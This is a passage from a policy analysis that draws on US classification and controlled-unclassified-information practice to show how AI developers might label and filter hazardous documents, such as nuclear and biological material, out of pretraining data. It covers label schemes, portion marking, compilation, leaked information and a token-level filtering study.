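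A violation also requires intent to injure the United States, or reason to believe that someone will use the information to injure it or to give a foreign nation an advantage. Zhang and Henderson think a court could find such "reason to believe" fairly easily. In their reading, Warren more or less took it for granted in the magazine's case once he had decided the article was dangerous. AI companies have publicly warned that their models might help people make such weapons, and a prosecutor could use those warnings against them.

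This is a plausible reading of the Act, but it relies heavily on the Progressive decision, which Zhang and Henderson acknowledge is not binding. Part 1045 raises another difficulty, because a new design produced by a company's chatbot would presumably count as privately generated information, which the Secretary or Deputy Secretary would have to classify in writing. If the chatbot reproduces a design that the government already keeps secret, the government could argue that no new decision is necessary.

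The Constitution might also be an obstacle. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment likely protects text that a language model generates but not the model's weights. They see the Atomic Energy Act as an administrative precedent for classifying AI research, a different proposal from treating a model's output as secret. They expect courts to regard such classification as a classic prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before publication. No court appears to have decided whether a model's output can be Restricted Data. Like Morland, developers can't consult the detailed guides, and Zhang and Henderson want the government to tell developers when a model would raise the question. They also doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use models to reconstruct nuclear secrets.

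### Removing a whole subject from training data

A developer could copy the default by removing every document about nuclear weapons, or about virology, unless an expert panel has released its topic. Labelers would probably agree more often, because "Is this paper about virology?" is easier to answer than "Would this paper help someone cause a pandemic?" But the rule would also remove many harmless documents. Suppose a corpus has 20,000 documents on nuclear weapons and energy, of which 100 contain hazardous technical detail. Removing all 20,000 would catch those 100, but with a precision of only 0.5%. The other 19,900 would include reactor safety manuals, histories of nuclear testing and medical advice on radiation. The rule would also miss hazardous documents that don't appear to be about the subject. Warren mentioned that G. I. Taylor, a British physicist, calculated the yield of the first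 nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, and a mathematical paper explaining such a method might read as ordinary fluid dynamics.

The two lists in Part 1045 suggest a better version. The panel could release whole topics in advance, such as reactor safety and the general effects of weapons, and hold back only detailed designs and whatever it has not yet considered. If this restored 19,000 of the harmless documents and none of the hazardous ones, precision would rise to 10%. But labelers would again have to distinguish general descriptions from critical details, so some of the disagreement would return. The panel would also need a deadline, because a harmless document still waiting when training starts is left out of that model's training data, and the developer may otherwise never release it.

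## Choosing how many labels to have

The Energy Department settles disputes about Restricted Data for the whole government. For most of the twentieth century, nobody did the same for sensitive but unclassified information, such as personnel files, contractors' bids and police reports. Agencies still wanted to protect it, so they invented their own labels.

### The labels in use before 2010

In 1971 a House subcommittee asked agencies how they marked records that they couldn't classify but wanted to keep from outsiders. The replies contained 58 different markings, according to *Security Classified and Controlled Information* (Relyea, 2008), a history for Congress. Agencies often cited only a handbook or circular for a marking, not a law.

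At a hearing the next year, William Blair of the State Department tried to explain one of the most common labels, "Limited Official Use." He called it an "administrative red flag," meaning that staff had to protect a document physically as if it were classified. But the label didn't determine whether the department could release the document to an outsider. Of the documents marked this way, the department would probably withhold a personnel file, for privacy reasons, but might release an internal advisory memo. Employees had no clear test for when to use the label, and a text classifier later failed to learn it.

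Agencies also used the same label to mean different things. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that 26 agencies were using 56 markings. At least 13 of them used "For Official Use Only," with at least five definitions. At least seven used "Law Enforcement Sensitive." The Commerce Department applied it to information about protecting senior officials, among other things, the federal personnel office applied it to investigators' sources and methods, and the Department of Homeland Security had no formal definition of it.

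Obama's memorandum of May 2009, in the Federal Register's *Classified Information and Controlled Unclassified Information* (2009), put the total at more than 107 markings and over 130 sets of procedures. This doesn't mean that the number had doubled in three years, because the counts may not have covered the same agencies or the same kinds of label. A task force of officials from 12 agencies then published a partial list of 117. The list from the CUI Task Force (2009) includes the same entry twice ("Source Selection Information") and many near-duplicates:

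- Official Use Only
- For Official Use Only
- Limited Official Use
- Limited Official Use Information
- Limited Use Only
- For Internal Use Only
- Agency Internal Use Only

Nobody could tell from these names which document needed more protection. If two agencies sent a police department similar reports marked "For Official Use Only," the police had to follow a different policy for each. Sometimes a report arrived marked "sensitive" with no instructions, and the officer who received it might hesitate to share it with other police or firefighters who needed it. Some people also wrongly treated the markings as a legal reason to withhold documents from the public or Congress. The task force concluded that poor training and oversight led many agencies to protect too much.

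### From a scale of sensitivity to a list of laws

The task force recommended replacing all of these with three labels, and suggested the names "Controlled-Low," "Controlled-Medium" and "Controlled-High." It also proposed banning new categories outside the common system, requiring central approval of each category, and ending protection after ten years unless another date or event applied.

Three labels are easier to remember than 117, but people can still disagree at every boundary between labels. Suppose two employees score the sensitivity of documents from 0 to 100, and one always scores 10 points higher than the other. If the documents are spread evenly over the scale, the two will disagree on roughly 10% of them when there is one cutoff. A scale of low, medium and high, plus a level for documents that need no protection, has three cutoffs, so they will disagree on roughly 30%.

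The government ended up with a system that mostly avoids such a scale. It is based on Executive Order 13556, which Obama signed in November 2010 (Federal Register, *Controlled Unclassified Information*, 2010). The order put the National Archives in charge of a single program for controlled unclassified information (CUI), and the Archives later delegated the work to ISOO. The director of the Archives' CUI office told Federal News Network that letting each agency manage sensitive information its own way had been acceptable for paper memos but was "absurd" in 2010 (*Executive Order seeks to simplify document classification*, 2010).

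Detailed rules followed in September 2016, in part 2002 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Together, the order and the regulation, eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), changed who could create a label:

- Agencies may use only the categories in a public online registry, and may not add protections of their own that are inconsistent with the program.
- Every category must have a basis in a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy. The task force would also have accepted an individual agency's policy, which would have let agencies keep many of their old labels.
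- The registry describes each category, cites the legal basis, and gives the marking and the rules for handling the information and ending its protection.
- If there is significant doubt about whether information belongs in the program, officials must leave it out.

The regulation divides controlled unclassified information (CUI) into CUI Basic and CUI Specified. If a law requires an agency to protect inspection records but doesn't specify how, the records are CUI Basic, and the agency follows a standard set of rules. If the law also specifies who may read the records or how to store them, they are CUI Specified, and the agency follows those requirements and uses the standard rules for anything the law doesn't cover.

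The rules for CUI Specified may be stricter than the standard ones or just different, so it isn't necessarily a higher tier. An employee doesn't have to estimate how sensitive a document is to decide whether it is CUI Specified, because the registry shows which laws contain specific instructions. The employee still has to recognize that the document fits a category, much as a derivative classifier has to recognize a fact listed in a guide.

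The Information Security Oversight Office's *Agency review* proposed changes to the registry to clear up confusion between categories and subcategories. According to the National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*, the registry dropped subcategories in April 2018. It still groups categories by subject, but only to help people find them.

### How far agencies have got

The task force had hoped that most agencies with a role in sharing terrorism information would finish by May 2013 and nearly all the others by May 2015. ISOO later set new deadlines, and agencies missed those too. ISOO tracked 82 departments and agencies, which reported this progress at the end of fiscal 2024:

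| Requirement | Deadline | Complete | Pending | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency policy on CUI | December 2020 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Physical protection | December 2021 | 51% | 44% | 5% |
| Protection on computer systems | December 2021 | 41% | 54% | 5% |

The first row makes the program look somewhat less complete than it is, since it gives a tiny commission the same weight as the Pentagon. Eleven of the 15 cabinet departments had finished their policies, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. But some of the agencies that handle the most sensitive information had not. The CIA expected to finish at the end of 2026, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence at the end of 2029. That office had committed to a common system for all its sensitive unclassified information before the task force reported in 2009. The National Archives, which runs the program,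 hadn't finished its own policy either.

ISOO blames the pandemic for some of the delay. The National Security Council's 2022 review, which also covered the 2010 order, caused more. Many agencies slowed or stopped work while they waited for new instructions that never came, and some offices presumably kept using their old labels.

The 2010 order still appears to be in force. The regulation cited it as its authority in June 2026, and no president appears to have replaced it.

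### The unfinished rule for contractors

Contractors hold much of the government's sensitive information, and the program binds them only through their contracts. The Defense Department already has rules for this, but most other agencies are waiting for a change to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main contracting rulebook. The Federal Register (2025) published a first proposal in January 2025, and officials issued a revised one on June 23, 2026.

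Lawyers told Starks (2026, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish*) that the final FAR rule on controlled unclassified information (CUI) could come by the end of 2026, and probably before President Trump's term ends. It still appears to be pending in early December. The revised proposal would give contractors 72 hours to report a breach, up from eight in the first version. It also drops a clause that would have required them to identify and report information that might be CUI, as Greenberg Traurig's *RFO Rulemaking Gives Contractors a Second Opportunity to Comment on FAR CUI* (2026) explains.

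Dropping that clause makes sense only if agencies mark their information reliably, and an industry source told Starks that they don't always do so. The source also said that many contractors don't know exactly what counts as CUI "despite their best efforts." Kyzer (2026), in *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved*, likewise found contractors still struggling with what they must protect and who is responsible for identifying it. This confusion persists even though the CUI program has had a public registry and a detailed regulation for years.

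### Whether the registry is too long

Secureframe, a compliance company, counts 126 categories in the registry, so the reform replaced more than 107 markings with an even longer list. One could fairly object that an employee can't remember 126 categories and that many of them must overlap.

The best defense is that the two numbers are counts of different things. An old marking could have several meanings and several sets of rules, often unpublished. Each new category has a public description, and all the CUI Basic categories share the same rules, so an employee who confuses two of them will usually still protect the document correctly. Most employees also need only a few categories for their work. ISOO couldn't have shortened the list much anyway. It can resolve conflicts between categories, but the 2010 order forbids it to reject any information that qualifies, so the length of the list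 depends mainly on how many laws and regulations call for protection.

A more serious objection is that the rules encourage people to mark documents by default. The task force wanted to protect information only where there was a "compelling requirement" to do so, but the regulation covers anything that a law requires *or permits* an agency to protect. A law can count as permission even if it says only that the agency "may" release something. An employee can therefore mark a document without asking whether its release would do any harm. Some contractors may also treat every doubtful document as CUI, because lawyers expect the new contracting rule to expose contractors to penalties if they fail to protect the information properly.

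The safeguards against unnecessary labels that defenders can point to are probably weaker than they look. These are the rule that significant doubt means no label and the regulation's warning that marking information wrongly may count as misuse. If an unmarked document leaks, someone will ask why it had no label, but people have much less reason to complain about an unnecessary label on a routine memo.

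ISOO concedes that the program hasn't yet solved the old problems of inconsistent marking and overly restrictive sharing, but considers full implementation an important step toward solving them. That may be right, but its figures measure only whether agencies have policies and safeguards in place, not whether two employees would now mark the same document alike. Even without that evidence, there is a strong case for common definitions, since employees can't apply a label consistently if their agencies disagree about what it means. There is less reason to think that the program has reduced unnecessary marking.

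### How many hazard labels a developer needs

A developer should have only as many hazard tiers as it has ways of handling documents. If it will only keep or remove them, two tiers are enough. A third makes sense if, for example, it plans to train a separate model for vetted researchers on some of the removed documents. Each Biosecurity Data Level similarly has its own access rules. A middle tier called "possibly hazardous" would probably become another "Limited Official Use," because experts could put any difficult document there without agreeing on what the label means. Experts who are unsure should instead be able to send a document for a second opinion. Subject categories are less of a problem, as long as "hazardous" leads to the same action in each. Separate categories for virology, toxic chemicals and nuclear weapons would help the developer send documents to the right specialists.

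Agencies invented labels partly because they had information to protect and no approved way to mark it, so a ban on new labels won't work for long unless teams can report the problem to someone. One panel should control the list, and the labeling software should accept only labels on it. A team that wants a new label should have to define it, give examples on both sides of the boundary, and explain what the developer would do differently with those documents. The panel should answer within days, and unlike ISOO, it should be free to refuse. Experts also need a comment field where they can record an unusual concern without creating a label. If the same comment keeps appearing, the panel may need to add a category or rewrite an existing one.

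## Labeling facts, paragraphs or whole documents

Once an organization has chosen its labels, it has to decide how much text each one covers. The US government uses three units together. A guide topic covers one fact or kind of fact, wherever it appears. A portion marking covers a single paragraph, title, table or figure. It is a symbol placed in front of that portion: (TS) for Top Secret, (S) for Secret, (C) for Confidential or (U) for Unclassified. A banner at the top and bottom of the page covers the whole document.

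The facts in a document determine its portion markings, which usually determine its banner. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the banner must show the highest level of any portion. A 300-page report with one Secret sentence therefore has the same banner as a report that is Secret throughout.

### Marking a four-paragraph memo

Consider an engineer who writes a 400-word memo about the new radar from the earlier examples. The radar's guide makes the measured range Secret, along with the transmitter's power and the antenna's size when both are in the same document. Everything else in the memo is Unclassified. The engineer would mark the memo like this:

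1. Split it into portions. The subject line is one of them, and the engineer marks it only for what it reveals by itself. "Results of the November radar test" gives nothing away, even though the text below it does.
2. Compare each paragraph with the guide and put the right symbol in front of it.
3. Check for combinations. The memo gives the transmitter's power but not the antenna's size, so the entry on the two together doesn't apply.
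4. Put the highest level, Secret, in the banner.
5. Add the engineer's name, the title of the guide and the date on which the secrecy ends.

| Portion | Content | Words | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject line | "Results of the November radar test" | Not counted | (U) |
| Paragraph 1 | Test schedule and staff | 120 | (U) |
| Paragraph 2 | The radar's purpose, and "beyond 200 kilometers" | 90 | (U) |
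| Paragraph 3 | The measured range, and how the team measured it | 40 | (S) |
| Paragraph 4 | Transmitter power, and a fault in the cooling system | 150 | (U) |
| Banner | The whole memo | 400 | SECRET |

Suppose only one 12-word sentence in paragraph 3 reveals the range. If the memo had no portion markings, a reviewer relying on the banner would withhold all 400 words, so the label's precision, measured in words, would be 3%. With the markings, the reviewer can withhold 40 words and release the other 360, which raises precision to 30%. Recall is 100% either way, because both labels cover the secret.

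The engineer could do better still by putting the range in its own bullet point. Bullets at different levels need separate markings, and a Secret bullet doesn't make the paragraph above it Secret. When only a small part of a document is classified, Obama's order requires the writer, whenever practicable, to move that part to a classified addendum or otherwise prepare a version that more people can read.

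Databases can mark search results too highly. If the software can't work out the right marking for a set of results, the default is the highest classification level of anything in the database. A harmless list of phone numbers might then have a Secret banner, along with a warning not to use it as a source for marking other documents.

### What portion markings are for

Portion markings save later readers from having to work out again which paragraphs are classified. Someone who quotes a paragraph from the memo can copy its marking. A reviewer preparing the memo for release can start with the paragraph marked (S), and an employee who suspects overclassification can challenge that paragraph alone.

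Labeling paragraphs is much better than labeling whole documents, but it still withholds some harmless text. The Defense Department Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Secretary of Defense’s Reported Use of a Commercially Available...* (2025) has a Secret banner, yet the public can read most of it, because most paragraphs are marked (U) for Unclassified and the censors mainly blacked out text in the ones marked Secret. Even the Secret paragraphs contain some harmless sentences. One gives the time at which American strikes on Yemen began, which also appears in an Unclassified paragraph of the same report.

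The investigation was partly about documents with no portion markings. In March 2025 the head of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth four emails about the strikes. Each email had a Secret banner but no markings on individual paragraphs. Two to four hours before the strikes, Hegseth posted launch times and aircraft types from the first email in a group chat that included a journalist on Signal, a commercial messaging app. Hegseth later wrote that he had used only "non-specific general details" that were either unclassified or safe for him to declassify.

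Under Obama's order, information keeps its classification level even if other required markings are missing, so the DoD Inspector General treated everything in the emails as Secret. The investigators accepted that Hegseth had the authority to decide what was classified, but found that he broke department rules by using a personal phone and an unapproved app. Portion markings would have shown which details the command considered secret, and which ones Hegseth was overruling it on, though they might not have changed what he did. The launch times would presumably have been marked (S), because Central Command's guide makes the operational movement of aircraft Secret.

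The same guide classifies "operations emails" as Secret. This is a poor guide topic because it names a kind of document instead of a fact. An employee who applied it literally would mark every paragraph of such an email (S), so the portion markings would add no information beyond what is in the banner.

### Costs, waivers and mistakes

Portion marking takes time because the writer has to decide how to mark every paragraph, bullet and chart, and each decision is another chance to make a mistake. If a writer marks each paragraph correctly 98% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, a 50-paragraph report has about a 36% chance of having no mistakes. Most of these mistakes will matter less than a wrong banner, because each affects only one paragraph.

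The rules make some allowance for the work that portion marking takes. Working papers need only an overall marking until the author sends them outside the office, files them permanently or keeps them for more than 180 days. Agencies can also ask ISOO for a temporary waiver for a specific category of information, but they have to show that other factors outweigh the benefits of portion marking and that the waiver won't get in the way of sharing information. The extra work alone is not ordinarily a good enough reason. A document with a waiver must carry a warning not to use it as a source for marking new documents, and the agency generally has to add the portion markings before sending it outside the agency.

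It is hard to tell how often writers get portion markings wrong. In fiscal 2024, ISOO found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents it checked at five agencies, but it gave no separate figure for portion markings, and the most common error was a missing list of sources. The Central Command emails suggest that training is not enough. When the DoD Inspector General recommended a review of the command's marking procedures, the command produced evidence that it already had a comprehensive training program with clear guidance on portion marking. Software that prompts email writers for the banner and portion markings, which ISOO recommends, may help more.

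The appeals panel, ISCAP, also used portion marking to resolve a dispute in fiscal 2024. The challenge came from someone with authorized access to classified information at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The panel upheld the NSA's decision to classify the information but required the agency to use granular portion markings that the panel specified. ISOO did not disclose what the information was. Presumably the panel agreed that some of it was secret but thought the existing markings didn't show precisely enough which parts.

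It is unclear whether other agencies have to follow this ruling. According to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), the panel's declassification decisions bind the whole government, and agencies must write them into their guides. But the NSA ruling left the information classified, so it may affect only the NSA.

### When harmless facts add up to a secret

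Paragraphs can together reveal a secret that none of them contains alone. Obama's order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that meets the usual standard for classification and that the individual items don't reveal.

Suppose the engineer deletes the memo's paragraph with the measured range and mentions the antenna's size in the paragraph about the test schedule. Each of the three remaining paragraphs is Unclassified and marked (U), but together they reveal the range, so the memo needs a Secret banner.

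Readers could easily mistake this for an error, or copy both paragraphs into an unclassified report because each is marked (U). The Code of Federal Regulations therefore requires clear instructions on when the portions form a classified compilation. The engineer might write: "Paragraphs 1 and 3 are Unclassified separately. Together they are Secret because they reveal the radar's range."

The engineer can do this only because the guide already covers the combination. If a derivative classifier notices that a combination reveals something new, an original classification authority has to make the decision. This leaves the decision to the right official, but only if someone notices the combination. A program with 200 unclassified facts has 19,900 possible pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. Drafters can't check them all, and an employee without the right technical background will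 miss combinations that a specialist would notice immediately.

People who know the rule may still apply it differently. The location of one warehouse may be harmless and a list of all 40 may be secret, but it is hard to say whether a list of 15 should be. The boundary of a document is also fairly arbitrary. If the engineer puts the transmitter's power in one report and the antenna's size in another, both reports are Unclassified under the radar's guide, but anyone who has both can calculate the range. If a colleague combines the two reports in one file, the file is Secret, although it contains nothing new.

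The rule is also easy to overuse, since a cautious official can find some relationship in almost any collection of facts. Requiring the official to identify and explain the relationship in writing should help, because a reviewer can then disagree with it.

### Removing words instead of documents

Developers can filter a pretraining corpus in even smaller units, down to individual tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models process. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared removing individual tokens with removing whole documents. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in and tried to make the models bad at it while keeping them good at related subjects such as biology.

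Rathi and Radford labeled the tokens without human experts. They started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each tending to respond to a particular theme. Anthropic's Claude models described the features and picked out the medical ones, and about 600 remained after a quality check. Rathi and Radford counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one, so that it would cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" rather than just the last word. They trained a small text classifier on these labels and ran it on the full corpus.

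They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Replacing the medical tokens with a placeholder made the largest model only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering out whole documents made it only as good as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth. Both methods lowered scores on two sets of medical exam questions to roughly the level of guessing, but token filtering worsened the model's open-ended medical answers more.

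Token filtering was also more precise. Using 521-million-parameter models, Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens removed from 3% to 50%. For the same loss of medical ability, the models with token filtering lost less ability in biology. Much as in the radar memo, this is because removing a smaller unit takes less harmless text with it.

In another of their experiments, Claude labeled whole sentences or whole documents, and every token took the label of the text around it. Text classifiers trained on these coarser labels were only slightly worse as filters, although they scaled less well to larger models. An expert may therefore be able to label sentences or longer passages even if the developer wants to remove single tokens. Mistakes in the labels mattered more than coarseness. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter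 much less effective. A lower cutoff, which removes more text, can make up for poor labels, but it also makes the model worse at everything else.

One reason for caution is that the largest model was tiny by current standards, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge that much larger ones might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that a filter misses. Another is that their text classifier detects medical knowledge, so the filter would leave in any text that makes a model better at medicine without containing that knowledge.

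Medical content is probably also easier to label than hazardous content, because labelers can recognize it by subject without judging harm. Rathi and Radford concede that filtering is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses, and they don't think it should be a developer's only safeguard.

### Which unit experts should label

Experts should probably label passages of about a paragraph. A single word is too small for an expert to judge, and a label on a whole document doesn't show which part the expert objected to. If two experts disagree about a 40-page review article, passage labels show whether they disagree about the same paragraph or one of them overlooked it. The developer can also decide later whether to remove the passage, the whole document or individual tokens, without asking the experts to relabel it. Government writers have to mark harmless paragraphs too,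 but experts could highlight only the hazardous passages, cite a guide topic for each, and confirm that they have read the rest. They should also be able to label a document hazardous when no single passage is, as long as they identify the relevant passages and explain what those reveal together.

Compilation is a bigger problem for a model than for a human reader, because a model learns from the whole corpus. A rule about two facts "in the same document" does not apply when the facts are in separate papers. Models can also learn from scattered fragments. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from short passages in English documents.

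This limits what labels of any size can do, but they can still help. Suppose a dangerous procedure requires three facts. Two are in thousands of textbooks, and the third is in only 30 papers. The guide can list the third fact as hazardous wherever it appears, so experts don't have to look for the combination. The developer would lose some papers that are harmless by themselves, and the model might still work out the missing fact. But if all three facts are in ordinary textbooks, the developer would have to remove much of the subject to keep them from the model, and would do better to rely on other safeguards.

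## Handling information that is already public

The government often keeps a fact classified after a newspaper has published it. Some of its reasons are good, but few of them apply to a pretraining corpus, where nearly every document is already public.

### Leaks and official releases

Under Obama's order, an unauthorized disclosure doesn't automatically declassify "identical or similar information." An official can decide that a leak has left nothing to protect, and the order requires agencies to declassify information that no longer meets the standard for classification. Until an official declassifies the new radar's range, an engineer who reads it in a newspaper must still mark it Secret in a test report.

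An official release is harder to undo. An agency can reclassify information that it has properly declassified and released only if:

1. The head of the agency personally approves in writing, document by document, to prevent "significant and demonstrable damage to the national security."
2. The agency can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it.
3. The agency promptly reports the decision to the National Security Advisor and ISOO.

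If the record was already open to the public at the National Archives, the Archivist closes it while ISOO's director decides whether to approve. The second condition probably rules out almost anything that people have copied online.

These conditions apply only to information released by someone with the authority to release it. If a reviewer at one agency releases another agency's secret by mistake, the secret legally remains classified, so withdrawing it doesn't count as reclassification. Years later, it can be hard to tell whether a release was authorized.

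### What counts as official acknowledgment

People who request documents under the Freedom of Information Act often argue that the information is already public. Courts accept this only if the government has officially acknowledged it. Sentelle (1990), in *Fitzgibbon v. Central Intelligence Agency*, set out a three-part test from an earlier case:

1. The information requested is as specific as the information already released.
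2. It matches the information already released.
3. The earlier release was official and documented.

Alan Fitzgibbon was a historian studying Jesus de Galindez, a critic of the Dominican dictatorship who disappeared in New York in 1956. A trial judge ordered the CIA to reveal the location of one of its stations because a congressional report had already disclosed a CIA presence in the Dominican Republic. The appeals court reversed the order because the report covered 1960 and 1961, while Fitzgibbon's documents were about 1956. It did not decide whether Congress can acknowledge something on the CIA's behalf. In a later case, the D.C. Circuit (2011) described a trial judge's view that the FBI can't.

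Two people applying this test would probably agree most of the time, since they mainly have to compare one text with another. How many people already know the fact does not affect the result.

The Supreme Court's *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022) took this reasoning further. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment at a secret detention site. The European Court of Human Rights had found "beyond reasonable doubt" that the site was in Poland, and a former Polish president had said that the CIA set it up with his knowledge. The CIA had never confirmed the location. The majority ruled that the government could block the testimony, because confirmation by an insider would leave "virtually no doubt" and could make foreign intelligence services less willing to cooperate. Justice Gorsuch dissented, writing that "we should not pretend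 it will safeguard any secret." Justice Kagan agreed that the location was protected but would have let the contractors describe Zubaydah's treatment without naming the country.

### The no-comment policy

The Energy Department applies similar reasoning to everyone who has access to its secrets. The Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) forbids them to comment on classified information in the open literature. A comment is anything that would help an outsider find the information, or confirm that it is classified or technically accurate. In practice:

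- Employees may read, save and send an unmarked article that contains classified information, but may not annotate it to show which part is classified or correct.
- They may collect articles on a broad subject such as uranium centrifuges, but may not limit the collection to articles that contain classified information.
- They may cite a well-known book if most of it is unclassified and the citation doesn't point to the classified part.
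- If a document has classification markings and its status is unclear, they may not email it or save it on an unclassified computer.

Saying "no comment" can also reveal a secret. If an employee answers nine questions about a weapon and declines the tenth, the listener learns which one is sensitive. The department therefore suggests refusing to discuss that type of information at all. However, if a disclosure is authoritative or credible enough, the policy requires the department to consider declassifying the information.

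### The WikiLeaks instructions

In 2010 WikiLeaks published a large number of classified American documents, including diplomatic cables. That December the White House budget office sent agencies a model notice for their staff. The *Notice to Employees and Contractors Concerning Safeguarding of Classified Information* (2010) said that the documents remained classified. It barred staff from opening documents marked classified on any device connected to unclassified government systems, including their own computers, because this could put classified material on those systems. Staff could still read news reports about the documents.

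Secrecy News' *Govt Response to Wikileaks Said to Cause More Damage* (2010) quotes a Department of Homeland Security official who called the result "ludicrous" because the official's grandmother could read the cables but the official could not. The official also thought the rule would make American staff worse at their jobs, because foreign officials would read the cables and assume their American counterparts had too, and those who hadn't would go into meetings unprepared.

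The government has two main arguments for keeping leaked information classified. One is that official confirmation adds information, because a foreign government that reads a rumor can't be sure it is true. The other is that if publication declassified information, any employee with a clearance could overrule the responsible official by sending a document to a reporter.

The first argument works well for a disputed claim, such as the location of a CIA site. It is weaker for the WikiLeaks documents, because the notice attributed the damage to the disclosure of "U.S. Government documents," which indicated that they were largely genuine. The second argument is a good reason to keep a leaked document formally classified, but it doesn't explain why employees shouldn't read it. The government could have kept the cables classified and let its staff read them. Rules like this one also reduce the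 system's credibility, since employees who must treat front-page news as secret may take other markings less seriously.

### Records withdrawn from the National Archives

Starting in 1999, agencies reviewed records on the open shelves of the National Archives and removed some that they believed others had released by mistake. After the historian Matthew Aid complained, the Information Security Oversight Office investigated. Its *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) counted ten of these reviews, which had removed at least 25,315 records. Of the 1,353 records the auditors sampled, 64% contained some information that clearly still met the standard for secrecy, 24% were clearly improper withdrawals, and 12% were questionable.

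The results varied widely between reviews:

| Review | Records withdrawn | Sampled | Proper | Questionable | Clearly improper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, records a researcher had put online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

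The overall 24% figure is probably too high as an estimate for all the withdrawn records. The auditors counted all of the emergency agency's withdrawals as improper because reclassification was banned at the time, though some of the records might have met the standard for secrecy. They sampled only about 2% of the Air Force's withdrawals, which were by far the most numerous. Weighting these five reviews by the number of records each removed gives about 12% clearly improper and 17% questionable.

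The Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006) treated the audit as a snapshot of classification across the government. That generalizes too far, because the sample contained only historical records that reviewers had already singled out.

Some of the mistakes were crude. Reviewers withdrew many records only because a CIA official's name was on the list of people who had received a copy, and others only because they contained the word "intelligence." The CIA also deliberately withdrew unclassified records so that nobody could tell which ones it cared about. This follows the same logic as refusing to discuss a whole subject, but it removed harmless historical records from public access.

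ISOO also criticized many withdrawals that were technically allowed. Agencies usually asked whether they could keep a record classified, but seldom whether they should. Some of the information was already in the government's published histories or in a public CIA database, and removing a record could draw attention to its contents. The auditors wanted the Archives to find out how long a record had been open, how often researchers had requested its box, and how widely others had published the information.

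### Added contribution as the test

Those last questions are much closer to what an expert labeling training documents needs to ask. Official confirmation hardly matters for training, because a model can learn from a leaked report whether or not anyone has confirmed it. The expert can't use secrecy as the test either, because treating every public document as harmless would leave almost nothing to remove.

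A better test is how much more a model could help someone cause mass harm if the developer added the document to the rest of its training data.

Experts labeling a document should consider what the model would learn from other documents anyway. If a fact is in thousands of textbooks and web pages, removing one more article achieves almost nothing. But experts shouldn't apply this reasoning to each copy separately. If a dangerous method appears in 30 papers, each paper adds little as long as the other 29 remain, so an expert who considered them one at a time could keep all 30. The expert should ask what the model would lose if the developer removed the whole group. Software could help by showing how many other documents in the corpus appear to contain the same fact.

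How hard the fact is to find also matters. A method in an old dissertation may be public, but someone would need to know that the dissertation exists, get a copy and recognize the important page. A model trained on it might give the method to anyone who asks. An obscure public document can therefore be more hazardous to include in training data than a famous one.

A document can make public information much more useful without adding any new facts. Howard Morland's article in *The Progressive* worried a judge partly because it brought scattered public information together, and the government's compilation rule covers similar cases. An explanation of why a procedure usually fails, and how to fix it, may help a novice more than the procedure itself.

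There is some evidence that public scientific literature can help people who want to cause mass harm. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes how al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax program after studying Western biomedical publications. The group set up a rudimentary laboratory but never carried out the large-scale release it planned. The publications were enough to start the program but not to complete it, so documents that supply the missing practical knowledge may deserve more attention than those that describe the basic science.

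### Factors that experts could score

Atanda and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, wrote their framework to help researchers decide whether to publish their own findings. On the first form, researchers assess whether a project could reveal a new kind of hazard, create a new instance of a known one, or amplify an existing one. They also consider who could misuse the information, how severe the harm would be, and what benefits the world would lose if they withheld it. A second, more detailed form includes questions about how novel and accessible the information is.

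Researchers then score likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5, and a matrix uses the two scores to assign the work to one of four risk groups. For example, a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 means intermediate risk, and the recommendation is to publish the results without the methods or sensitive data. If the risk is higher, the researchers would share the results only with selected people or not do the work.

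Atanda and colleagues tried out the questions in a tabletop exercise and on RAND projects, but they don't report whether two reviewers would give the same scores. They also warn that the matrix is crude for unlikely disasters, since it can put probabilities of 0.01% and 1% in the same group. This would be a serious problem for training documents, because almost any document has only a tiny chance of contributing to an attack, so nearly all of them would get the lowest likelihood score.

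A developer could keep the consequence score and replace likelihood with the three parts of added contribution:

| Factor | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model would lose without this document and others like it | Almost nothing | Some useful detail | Knowledge found nowhere else in the corpus |
| How hard the fact is to find | In an encyclopedia | In specialist journals | In an obscure archive |
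| How much the text gathers or explains | Mentions the fact | Summarizes several sources | Puts scattered steps in order and explains common mistakes |

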